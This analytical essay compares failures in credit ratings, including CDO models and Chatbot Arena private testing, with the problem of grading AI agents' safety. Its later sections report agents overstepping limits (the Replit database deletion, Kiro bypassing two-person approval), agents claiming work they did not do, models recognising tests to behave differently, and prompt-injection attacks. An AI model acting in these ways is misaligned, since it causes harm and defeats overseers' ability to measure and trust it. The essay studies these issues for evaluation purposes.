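The best case for competition comes from insurance. For decades, A.M. Best dominated the American market for ratings of insurers' financial strength, with almost no competition until S&P entered in the late 1980s. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2000, after matching their scales by the wording of each grade.

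When both S&P and Best rated an insurer, S&P gave the same grade in 57.7% of cases, a lower one in 38.3% and a higher one in 4.0%. Through 1998, the average insurer that asked S&P for a rating was 56% less likely to become insolvent within a year than the average insurer that Best rated. S&P was giving similar grades to a much safer group of companies, so its standards were stricter.

An insurer may pay for a stricter grade to distinguish itself from weaker insurers. Suppose that Best gives an A to every insurer that deserves a score between 80 and 90, and that buyers treat them all as an 85. Buyers then undervalue an insurer that deserves 89. If S&P's A starts at 86, that insurer can use it to show that it is stronger than an insurer that deserves 81. If S&P used the same cut-off as Best, buyers would learn nothing new from its grade, and the insurer would have no reason to pay for it. These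 figures are invented, but the reasoning comes from Doherty and colleagues, who also found that Best responded to S&P's entry by disclosing more information. In 1992, for instance, Best split two of its grades into finer steps.

Several conditions helped. Nearly all the insurers that went to S&P already had a public rating from Best, so S&P had to give buyers information that Best's rating didn't. A bank arranging a CDO, by contrast, could hide a strict opinion and look for another. Companies that buy business insurance also care whether their insurer will survive, and many brokers would not recommend one that Best rated below A−. Finally, S&P had a valuable reputation in bond ratings to protect, whereas many of the new firms that grade AI agents lack a comparable reputation.

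Some people in the industry want more competition, including Sibthorpe, an executive at Morningstar DBRS, one of the agencies that would benefit. In *Finishing What Congress Started*, Sibthorpe points out that S&P and Moody's each rate more than 94% of the American investment-grade corporate bonds sold to the public, while newer agencies have gained ground in structured finance. Sibthorpe treats structured finance as proof that competition can work and attributes this to the low cost of changing agencies between deals. That low cost also makes shopping and catering possible, and Sibthorpe offers no figures on whether the ratings became more accurate.

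The insurance case suggests that when a vendor with an excellent agent has an A, but so do half its competitors, it has a reason to pay for a harder test, provided that buyers can tell which test is harder. If buyers see only the letter, a vendor with a weaker agent gains by choosing the grader most likely to give it an A.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A bond issuer has only a few agencies to choose from, but an AI company can make dozens of versions of a product, have one grader test them all, and publish the best result. This inflates scores in the same way as shopping among graders, and it has already happened on a well-known leaderboard for AI models.

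On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, which measure which answers people prefer and provide little evidence about safety. But the site's rules on what to publish raise the same problem as the rules for a trust score would.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's match-ups from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous entries. They found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, while Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Companies could withhold the scores of versions they did not release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

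They also tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulated gains from private testing are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the live experiment is the better guide.

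The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on such tests had been public since March 2024. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions. It also said that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise.

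The last point is correct, but it doesn't address the criticism. A company that can choose among noisy scores benefits from the noise even when every grader is honest, as in the example with three graders.

The operator's better argument is that the gain is small. It estimates that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes come in. The best of 50 random draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points in each score. The margins on Cohere's two identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had voted. With standard errors of 5 to 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would gain between 10 and 21 points from luck alone. That is small on a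 scale where scores exceed 1,000, but in Cohere's experiment four models fell within a gap of 17 points.

LMArena also argued that private tests benefit users by helping companies find their best model. That is true if the versions really differ and the company releases the one that won. Meta did not make clear that the Llama 4 version it entered was different from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it added the public version to the site separately.

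Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, without letting companies withdraw any, and to limit each company to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on April 30, 2026, lets any company test several unreleased versions if there is room. Arena reports the results to the company privately, and the company may withdraw a version before the test is finished. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins, and Arena always releases the score.

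When a company tests a version in secret and then releases it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had promised this label only where a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to every company but sets no specific number of votes. A company that offers a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it doesn't.

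Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, but it works slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. An 11-point gain from 3,000 votes would fall to about 5 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after 27,000. This method needs a steady supply of free votes, which a grader that runs expensive security tests does not have.

The same questions now apply to agents. A later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extends them to the site's agent mode and still allows private tests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 describes a score for how reliably a model uses the command line.

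### Several scanners for one agent

RiskRubric's second version, in which several scanners use the same method, could reduce these problems or add to them. If the Alliance averages the scores of three scanners with independent errors, the agent that deserves 70 gets a B only 4% of the time. If the vendor can publish only the highest of the three scores, the agent gets a B 40% of the time.

Scanners may also miss the same problems, so the right-hand column of this table assumes that half of the variance in their errors comes from a common cause.

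| What buyers see | Chance of an undeserved B, independent errors | Chance of an undeserved B, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner's score | 16% | 16% |
| Average of all three | 4% | 11% |
| Best of three | 40% | 32% |

More scanners therefore add confidence when they make different mistakes, test the same version of the agent and have all their scores counted. RiskRubric's confidence index only counts scanners, so it would not reveal a missing result. Suppose five scanners test the agent, and the two lowest scores never reach the Alliance. The other three would average 72.8, almost three points too high. Three scanners chosen in advance would average 70, but the index would be the same in both cases.

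Whether anyone could do this depends on who orders the scans and who can withhold a result. Catteddu's list of duties for scanner firms doesn't include publishing every result. It requires a firm to keep its raw test results for audit, but an auditor can't ask for results from a scan they don't know about. A firm must also disclose when it scores its own or an affiliate's products, but not when it scores a customer's, even though customers are the more likely source of pressure on a firm that also sells security services.

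Scanners also have a duty to produce stable scores when they retest the same system. This limits what a vendor can gain by repeating the same scan until its agent happens to score well. But the vendor can still try different scanners, or submit many versions of its agent made by changing a few lines of instructions.

A common method should also make catering harder, since a firm can't simply lower its own pass mark. But Moody's and S&P had published methods too, and Griffin and colleagues found the catering in the adjustments made outside the models. The raw results that scanner firms must keep would be most useful for detecting such adjustments, if the Alliance compares them with the published scores and asks about any score that moved towards a rival's.

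## How the models behind AAA mortgage securities failed

Moody's and S&P's models were already unreliable when the agencies adjusted the results to match each other. An agency could treat a company's default as a separate event, but to grade a tranche it had to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. Nearly all its data came from years when American house prices were rising.

### Default correlation

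*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with an example of two bonds. Each is due to pay $1 and has a 10% chance of default. An arranger pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim goes unpaid if either bond defaults, and the senior claim only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time, so it is much safer than either bond. If the two bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time, so pooling has not made it any safer.

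The effect is greater in a larger pool. Suppose a pool has 100 home loans, each with a 5% lifetime chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.004%, or one in 27,000. Fitch put the ten-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds at 0.19%, so this tranche would easily qualify for a AAA rating.

Now suppose that one year in ten is a bad year to lend. Loans made in a bad year have a 23% chance of default, and loans made in any other year have a 3% chance. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3%). But in a bad year more than 15 loans will almost certainly fail, so the tranche's chance of a loss is just under 10%, about 2,600 times as high as before.

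Much milder bad years are also enough to cost the tranche its AAA:

| Default rate, bad year | Default rate, other years | Correlation between two loans | Chance that more than 15 fail | Highest grade that Fitch's default rates would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.004% | AAA |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.005 | 0.27% | AA+ |
| 14% | 4% | 0.02 | 3.2% | BBB |
| 23% | 3% | 0.08 | 9.7% | BB+ (junk) |

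The third column is the ordinary statistical correlation between the outcomes of two loans. In the last row, a given pair of loans has a 0.61% chance of both defaulting, compared with 0.25% if they were independent, so the correlation is (0.0061 − 0.0025) / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.08. An analyst who studied the loans one at a time would see the same 5% chance of default in every row.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission compared independent defaults to coin flips, and the mortgage securities in CDOs to slices of bread, because if one slice is mouldy, others in the loaf probably are too. The mortgage securities failed together because they all depended on the housing market, and AI agents could fail together if they share a base model.

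### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see what happens when an agency gets its inputs slightly wrong. Each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it defaulted. In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. With these inputs, the middle tranche qualified for a BBB− rating, and the senior tranche, which made up 88% of the pool, qualified for AAA.

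The 40 middle tranches were then pooled and divided in the same way to make a CDO-squared, which is a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs. Although everything in the pool was rated BBB−, 94% of the CDO-squared's value qualified for a AAA rating.

The next table shows the grades each tranche would deserve if one input turned out differently. It omits pluses and minuses.

| Input | Middle tranche of a pool | Senior tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared | Senior tranche of the CDO-squared |
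|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (5% default, 0.20 correlation) | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% default | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% default | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| 0.40 correlation | BB | A | B | AAA |
| 0.60 correlation | B | BBB | C | AAA |

(These correlations apply to a hidden variable behind each default, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.)

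At a default rate of 7.5%, the bonds would still be rated BB, but the middle tranche of the CDO-squared would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected value. The senior tranche of an ordinary pool would fall to A at a 10% default rate, but its expected payment would drop by only 0.01%. The investment grades are so close together, with yearly default rates from 0.02% at AAA to 0.75% at BBB−, that a tiny change in risk can lower a security's rating by several steps.

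CDOs of mortgage securities were in effect CDO-squareds, because the mortgage securities they held were already tranches. According to Moody's figures in the same paper, CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

The simulation does not represent any particular market, and it understates the risk of the CDO-squared because it assumes that defaults in one pool are unrelated to defaults in another. A national fall in house prices hits every pool at once, so real mortgage CDOs were probably more fragile than the simulated ones.

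Coval and colleagues think the agencies could correct for this by treating their inputs as uncertain. In the example with 100 loans, an analyst who sees a 90% chance that the default rate is 3% and a 10% chance that it is 23% should put the tranche's chance of a loss at 9.7%. This matches the result for one bad year in ten, because a mistake about the default rate affects all the loans together. An analyst who instead averages the two rates and puts 5% into the model gets 0.004%. The correction would also mean far fewer AAA securities to sell.

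Their other criticism applies even if an agency gets the default probability right. A company can go bankrupt through bad luck even in a boom, but in a large pool the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so a senior tranche fails mainly when the whole economy is in trouble. Investors should therefore demand more interest on it than on a corporate bond with the same rating, since it will lose money just when their other investments do. Ratings don't reflect this difference because they measure how likely a loss is, not whether it would come in a downturn. Coval and colleagues found that the extra interest on senior CDO tranches was much too low.

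### Data from a rising market

Estimating correlations requires a record of defaults, and the newer kinds of mortgage had almost none. Moody's acknowledged this in an early account of its method and relied on its analysts' judgement instead. Discussing the correlations with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO unit, said they "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related they thought different types of mortgage security were.

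In June 2005, according to testimony by Witt (2010), Moody's replaced these guesses with estimates based on data. But the data came from a period when house prices were rising, very few borrowers missed payments, and unusual mortgages were a small niche. Moody's raised its correlation estimate for securities that came from the same region or had the same company collecting the payments, but made other technical choices that lowered it. It ended up treating two mortgage securities as less correlated than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans.

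In the example with 100 loans, data from only ordinary years would show a default rate of 3% and no sign of correlation. An analyst using that data would estimate the chance of more than 15 defaults at less than one in ten million. More data from ordinary years would only make the analyst more confident in this wrong estimate.

Fitch had a similar problem. Coval and colleagues quote an investor, Robert Rodriguez, on a call with Fitch on March 22, 2007. According to Rodriguez, Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a percentage in the low to mid single digits each year. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2% for an extended period. With a 2% fall, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

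The loan data were also getting worse, and Moody's did not verify them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* cites FBI warnings about mortgage fraud from 2004 on, and an industry institute's report that loans with suspected fraud rose 30% in 2006. In an August 2006 email, an S&P director who evaluated mortgage servicers described "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud". If an appraiser overstates a home's value, the model will understate the lender's loss after a default, even if its formulas are sound.

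Errors in the mortgage ratings carried over into the CDO ratings because Moody's CDO analysts used the grades their colleagues had given the mortgage securities and did not look at the underlying loans. Relying on those grades also meant the agency could count the benefit of diversification twice. A mortgage security might already contain loans from all over the country, so most of its remaining risk came from the national housing market. Pooling a hundred such securities did little to reduce that risk, but the new pool counted as more diversified in the CDO model and could receive higher grades.

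Witt proposed to check a few CDOs for this problem by examining the securities inside them. Witt's superiors approved, but contractual disagreements prevented the purchase of the necessary software. Witt had earlier developed a method that put correlation directly into the model, but Moody's took about a year to start using it for CDOs.

Other former employees described similar delays to the Senate subcommittee in April 2010. *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built* (Risk.net) reported that managers had ignored warnings about outdated models and had refused to reassess existing deals for fear of losing market share. Raiter (2010), who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*. Former managers have some reason to blame others, but his point about oversight is sound because the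 law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of rating models, as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* notes.

### Building a security to pass the test

Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the banks arranging CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A CDO's prospectus typically made certain grades a condition of the sale. If an agency would not give those grades, the bank could change the size of the tranches and try again.

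A bank therefore had no reason to give AAA investors more protection than the model required. If a AAA tranche had to survive losses of 30%, one that could survive 30.7% passed, and any further protection cost the bank money. Because so many deals were close to the threshold, even a small error in setting it would give many of them the wrong rating.

The choice of assets mattered too. Suppose the model gives every loan of a certain type a 5% chance of default, but the true chance is 3% for half of these loans and 7% for the other half. The riskier loans pay more interest, so a bank that fills its pool with them earns more and gets the same rating, without lying to anyone. Even if defaults are independent, the chance that more than 15 of the 100 loans default is then 0.16%, about 40 times the model's estimate.

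Something like this seems to have happened to mortgage CDOs. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) examined all the assets in 528 CDOs issued from 2005 on and found that these securities later performed much worse than others with the same rating. The rating would have misled investors whether the arrangers deliberately chose the worst securities in each grade or bought whatever paid the most interest.

Partnoy warned before the crisis that agencies were giving markets a chance to "arbitrage the credit rating agencies' mistakes". Keeping the models secret would have helped only a little, because a bank that can submit one draft after another will learn roughly what it needs to get the rating it wants. Agencies could have made this arbitrage harder by checking rated securities for risks that the model left out, and by changing the model when they found any.

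### Adjustments beyond the model

Griffin and Tang examined how one of the three large rating agencies, which they do not name, rated 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency's model was fairly conventional, since it gave an average AAA share of 63%, compared with 58% from a simple simulation with similar inputs.

On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The cushion protecting AAA investors was therefore 24.5% of the deal instead of 36.6%, a third thinner than the model required. The agency raised the AAA share above the model's figure in 84% of deals, and the average adjustment grew to 18.2 percentage points in 2007.

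The agency raised the AAA share most for deals with the weakest model results. In the lowest fifth of deals, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the model supported 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing. Very different CDOs therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

A rating can properly differ from the model's result. Agencies said openly that committees decided ratings and could consider factors the model left out, such as insurance or the manager's experience. But Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained very little of the adjustments. Deals with more collateral relative to their debts even got smaller adjustments.

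CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, even among deals of the same type and year. This is evidence against the agency having had good reasons that the data don't show, because adjustments made for good reasons should have made the ratings more accurate. The effect was moderate. With all the controls included, the estimate implies that ten extra percentage points of AAA raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about a fifth.

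Griffin and Tang also found that the agency did not follow its own published default limits. According to the journal version of their study (2012), 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for an AA. New deals mostly complied after that, but the agency kept judging older ones by the looser limits, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser limits added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments did. With both the adjustments and the looser limits taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB.

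### Honest error and bias

Errors in the models explain the size of the collapse better than bias does. The 2009 version of the study breaks down both the adjustments and the later downgrades by type of CDO:

| What the CDO held | CDOs in the sample | Average addition to the AAA share | AAA ratings downgraded by mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 393 | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 96 | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
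| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 373 | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

The agency's adjustments were most generous for CDOs of corporate loans, which had far fewer downgrades than mortgage CDOs, although mass downgrades of the loan CDOs had begun only in April 2009 and their figure was still rising. Without the adjustments, the AAA investors in an average mortgage CDO would have had a cushion of about 28% instead of 20%. The larger cushion would have helped in a CDO with fairly good assets, but a CDO full of BBB subprime securities from early 2007 would have needed far more than 28%. By August 2008, an index of those securities had fallen to about 5 cents on the dollar, according to Coval and colleagues.

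Many people outside the agencies made the same mistake. Regulators let banks hold less capital against AAA securities, and investment banks kept large amounts of the senior tranches they could not sell. Some of their managers may have cared more about that year's profits than the risk, but a bank that expected its AAA securities to collapse would have had good reason to get rid of them.

Honest error cannot easily explain why an agency would exceed its own model's result in 84% of deals, or apply looser limits than it published. Data from a housing boom can make a model too optimistic, but that doesn't explain why staff adjusted the result after the model had produced it. The difference between the published and applied limits is easier to explain as error, because the agency was stricter than it needed to be at the bottom of the scale. But it was too lenient for grades of BBB+ and above,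 which covered 95% of the rated amount.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency. The ratings department, which dealt with new business, used more favourable assumptions about CDOs than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards. Neither changes in the assets nor the time between the two reports explained the difference. CDOs with more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. This is good evidence of bias, because both departments belonged to the same firm but had different financial incentives.

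Emails and testimony support this. In 2004, S&P managers planned to discuss changing their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals", according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst at Moody's, testified that the head of structured finance had talked to the banks about which analysts were difficult, then asked him for a reason not to fire him. S&P's president, however, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC's evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing emails out of the more than two million it examined.

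The evidence therefore supports a mixture of the two causes, which probably reinforced each other. Banks soon complained if a model was too strict, but nobody complained about a lenient one until the securities failed. Honest mistakes that made a model too lenient could therefore survive for years. Structured finance brought in 44% of the revenue of Moody's parent company in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues, yet Witt never got the software to check the CDO model.

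## What an agent's grade can and cannot measure

The credit rating agencies misjudged how many mortgages would default together. But a default is a clearly defined event, and the agencies have decades of records. A grader of AI agents first has to decide which event its grades should predict.

### What counts as a failure

An agent can leak a file, delete the wrong one, pay a fraudulent invoice or obey an instruction that an attacker planted in an email. Some cases are easy to classify. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts the Replit case as realised harm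 and the Copilot case only as a demonstration.

Their registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends heavily on who publishes the reports. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm, and without the ten largest sources the share would be 40%. Each record also counts once, whether it describes one user's lost files or a malware campaign with many victims.

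None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they did. Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to use the registry to rank vendors or to estimate the risk of deploying an agent. They disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells agent-security products, but this warning does little to help those sales.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used a different definition and two older databases, and found 695 incidents. They counted any breakdown between an agent and a person that had bad consequences for the people using or encountering the agent. They also checked 280 random records that their search had excluded, and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualified. Neither collection includes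 incidents that nobody reported.

Cybersecurity ratings of companies are further along. Mastercard's RiskRecon service grades companies from A to F, and Mastercard's *Risk Assessment* states that companies with an F have breaches more often than companies with an A. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but it is the right kind of claim because it links a grade to an event that outsiders can count. However, A against F is the easiest comparison on the scale, and someone choosing an agent is more likely to be deciding between an A and a B.

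### How many failures a grader would need

Suppose a grader defines failure as "the agent caused documented harm within a year", and the true rate is 1% for A agents and 2% for B agents. If the grader follows 100 of each, it can expect one failure among the As and two among the Bs. But about 39% of the time, the B agents would have no more failures than the A agents, just by chance.

A common standard in statistics is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of agents the grader must follow at each grade is then roughly

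7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²,

where a and b are the two failure rates and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5%. For rates of 1% and 2%, the answer is about 2,300 agents at each grade.

| Failure rate of A agents | Failure rate of B agents | Agents needed at each grade | Expected failures, both grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 190 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 | 31 |
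| 1% | 5% | 280 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 70 |

The last row has ten times as many agents as the second but the same number of failures. The number of recorded failures limits the grader, which needs about 70 to show that agents graded B fail twice as often as those graded A. S&P counted 130 corporate defaults in 2024 alone. The registry's 81 harms, collected over almost five years, would be just enough to compare two grades, and only if someone had graded all the agents in advance and knew how many others had caused no harm.

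No grader has thousands of different agents at each grade. Adversa's ranking covers a little over 100 agents in total. A grader could count customers instead, and follow 2,300 companies that use agents graded A. But if those companies all use the same three products, a flaw in one product could cause hundreds of failures at once, so the sample contains much less information than 2,300 independent cases would.

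Small samples also limit tests done before release. RiskRubric's first version used at least 200 adversarial prompts per model. If one agent fails on 5% of such prompts and another on 7%, the worse agent will get the better result on a 200-prompt test about one time in six. An agent that resists all 200 could still have a true failure rate of up to 1.5%.

Agents become harder to grade as they improve. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 completed 43% of 690 workplace tasks, and the best in 2026 completed 97.7%. The 2026 agent failed about 16 tasks, so a ranking of the top agents on this test would depend on a handful of tasks.

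### One number from many scores

Most schemes add up several scores, and a good total can contain a terrible part. Under the version 2 weights that Catteddu announced for RiskRubric, security counts for 20% and each of the other five pillars for 16%. An agent that scores 95 on those five and 20 on security gets

0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 20 = 80.

An agent that scores 80 on every pillar gets the same total as the lopsided one, but is clearly the better choice for a company that wants to connect an agent to its customers' accounts. With security at its old weight of 25%, the lopsided agent would have scored 76, so poor security lowers the total slightly less under the new weights. Catteddu's post mentions no minimum score for any pillar, though the planned adjustments for each type of system could add one. Buyers who look up the pillar scores will see the problem, but people use a single grade to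 avoid having to do that.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project for India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, calculates an agent's trust score as a weighted sum of ten components. It caps the total at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on security, on reporting its tools' results faithfully, or on following the expected steps. Security has a weight of only 8%, so without the cap an agent with 20 on security and 95 on everything else would get 89 instead of 30.

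Because of the cap, an error of a few points in one component can change the total by 60. If the same agent scored 31 on security, its total would be almost 90. This sensitivity may be acceptable because the cap makes a serious weakness visible, but it requires careful measurement of the critical components. Nag and colleagues ran each task once. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged all the results, including its own, and came first with 95.1.

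Averaging can also undo the cap. GPT-5 was capped at 30 on two of the nine tasks, an attack by email and a jailbreak. It scored between 90 and 99 on the other seven, so its published average was 80.6, almost the same as the lopsided agent's total under RiskRubric. To prevent this, a grader must apply the cap to the final number. AgentAudit's labels also do not always match its scores. It classified Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour on the email task as "unsafe compliance", which means carrying out a malicious instruction, but gave it 91 on that task.

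Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated their weights, and the same is true of other schemes. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a risk score that adds extra points when two dangerous features occur together, such as the power to change data and the absence of human approval. This is sensible, but the weights come mainly from expert judgement and published guidance. As a check, Quadri reconstructed the Replit agent from public accounts and got a risk score of 91, or "critical". Quadri calls this one data point, and it is weak evidence because many agents that never deleted a database have the same features and would presumably score as high.

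### Whether the same agent gets the same result

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another with the same settings. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They ran 50 of the tasks five times with every configuration. Depending on the configuration, 18 to 46% of the repeated tasks received scores in more than one band (pass, partial or fail).

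This measure of stability also varied between campaigns. The configuration in which 46% of the 50 tasks changed band used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate campaign on 87 tasks, including the same 50, only 25% changed band. The configuration passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 in all five.

These swings matter less for an overall grade than for a particular job. In the larger campaign, the variance between repeats of a task was 0.040, where the top score is 1. If tasks vary independently, the average over 108 tasks has a standard error of only about 2 points out of 100. A grade based on that average could be quite repeatable even though the agent succeeds only sometimes on half of the tasks it can do. A company that buys the agent for one of those tasks would learn little from the grade about how reliably it does that task.

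Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the agents had earned their passes. In some passing runs, the agent gave the right answer without having computed it or read it anywhere, or copied it from the prompt when the task required a calculation. This happened in 1 of 22 passes for Claude Opus 5 and in 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 17 to 55 of the 97 tasks that the researchers could regrade, agents also claimed to have completed work that they had not done. These false claims do not show that the agents intended to deceive anyone.

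Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (23%) met all four conditions: regrading confirmed the pass, the answer was traceable, the agent made no serious false claim, and the result was stable. The test is strict because a task automatically failed if nobody could rerun its grading program. Excluding those tasks raises the share to 26%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42%) met all four conditions, and instability was the most common reason for failure.

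One of the rejected passes was a medical task on which GPT-5.6 Sol had received full marks. The prompt contained the answer the agent was supposed to work out. In five more attempts, the agent scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites research on several agent benchmarks in which consistency between runs improved more slowly than accuracy. Rising scores may therefore lead buyers to overestimate how dependable agents have become.

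### How a correct grade becomes wrong

A vendor can update an agent at any time after a grader has tested it, and the grader can't assume that the new version is at least as good as the old one in every respect. On Terminal-Bench, the share of passes that survived all four checks rose from 11% to 38% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 47% to 57% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The samples are small, and both increases could be partly chance. But on Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 was less stable than Opus 5, with 38% of tasks changing band instead of 22%.

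The customer can change the agent too, even after approval. Quadri's examples are swapping the model, adding a tool that can write data, and weakening the agent's instructions. Quadri's system detects such changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the current configuration with that of the approved one. This should work for settings the configuration records, but it would presumably miss a vendor's update to a model that keeps its old name.

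An agent's permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. If it had only been allowed to suggest changes, an engineer could have rejected the mistake. A vendor's grade can't account for this difference if the customer sets the permissions. Incident records don't help yet either, because the registry lists tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records.

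Vendors can also tune an agent to a test they know, much as Meta entered a customised Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena. How much this distorts a safety grade depends on what the test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. The cases covered three of the registry's twelve types of system. They also left out harm that occurs without an attacker, yet 92 of the registry's records involved no attacker, and real harm occurred in 87 of those. A vendor could therefore train an agent to a perfect score on InjecAgent without making a deletion like Replit's any less likely.

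A harder problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that the most advanced models are increasingly able to do this. They cite METR, an independent evaluator, for the view that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. They give no figure for how often models behave differently under test, so the size of the effect on grades is uncertain.

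Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. The grader will measure a rate of 2%. Ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of 2%. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because its engineers wrote software to recognise the test. A model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

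### Agents that fail together

A company that runs many agents also needs to know whether they will fail at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that agents built on one model could together exceed a firm's risk limits even though each looks acceptable alone. Separate grades can't rule this out, just as a 5% chance of default on each loan did not show whether a senior tranche was safe.

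The base model seems to account for much of how an agent performs. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran six models in three software frameworks for building agents. Changing the framework moved a model's scores by no more than 2 or 3 points, and the mix of errors stayed about the same. Two vendors that build on the same model may therefore sell agents with the same weaknesses.

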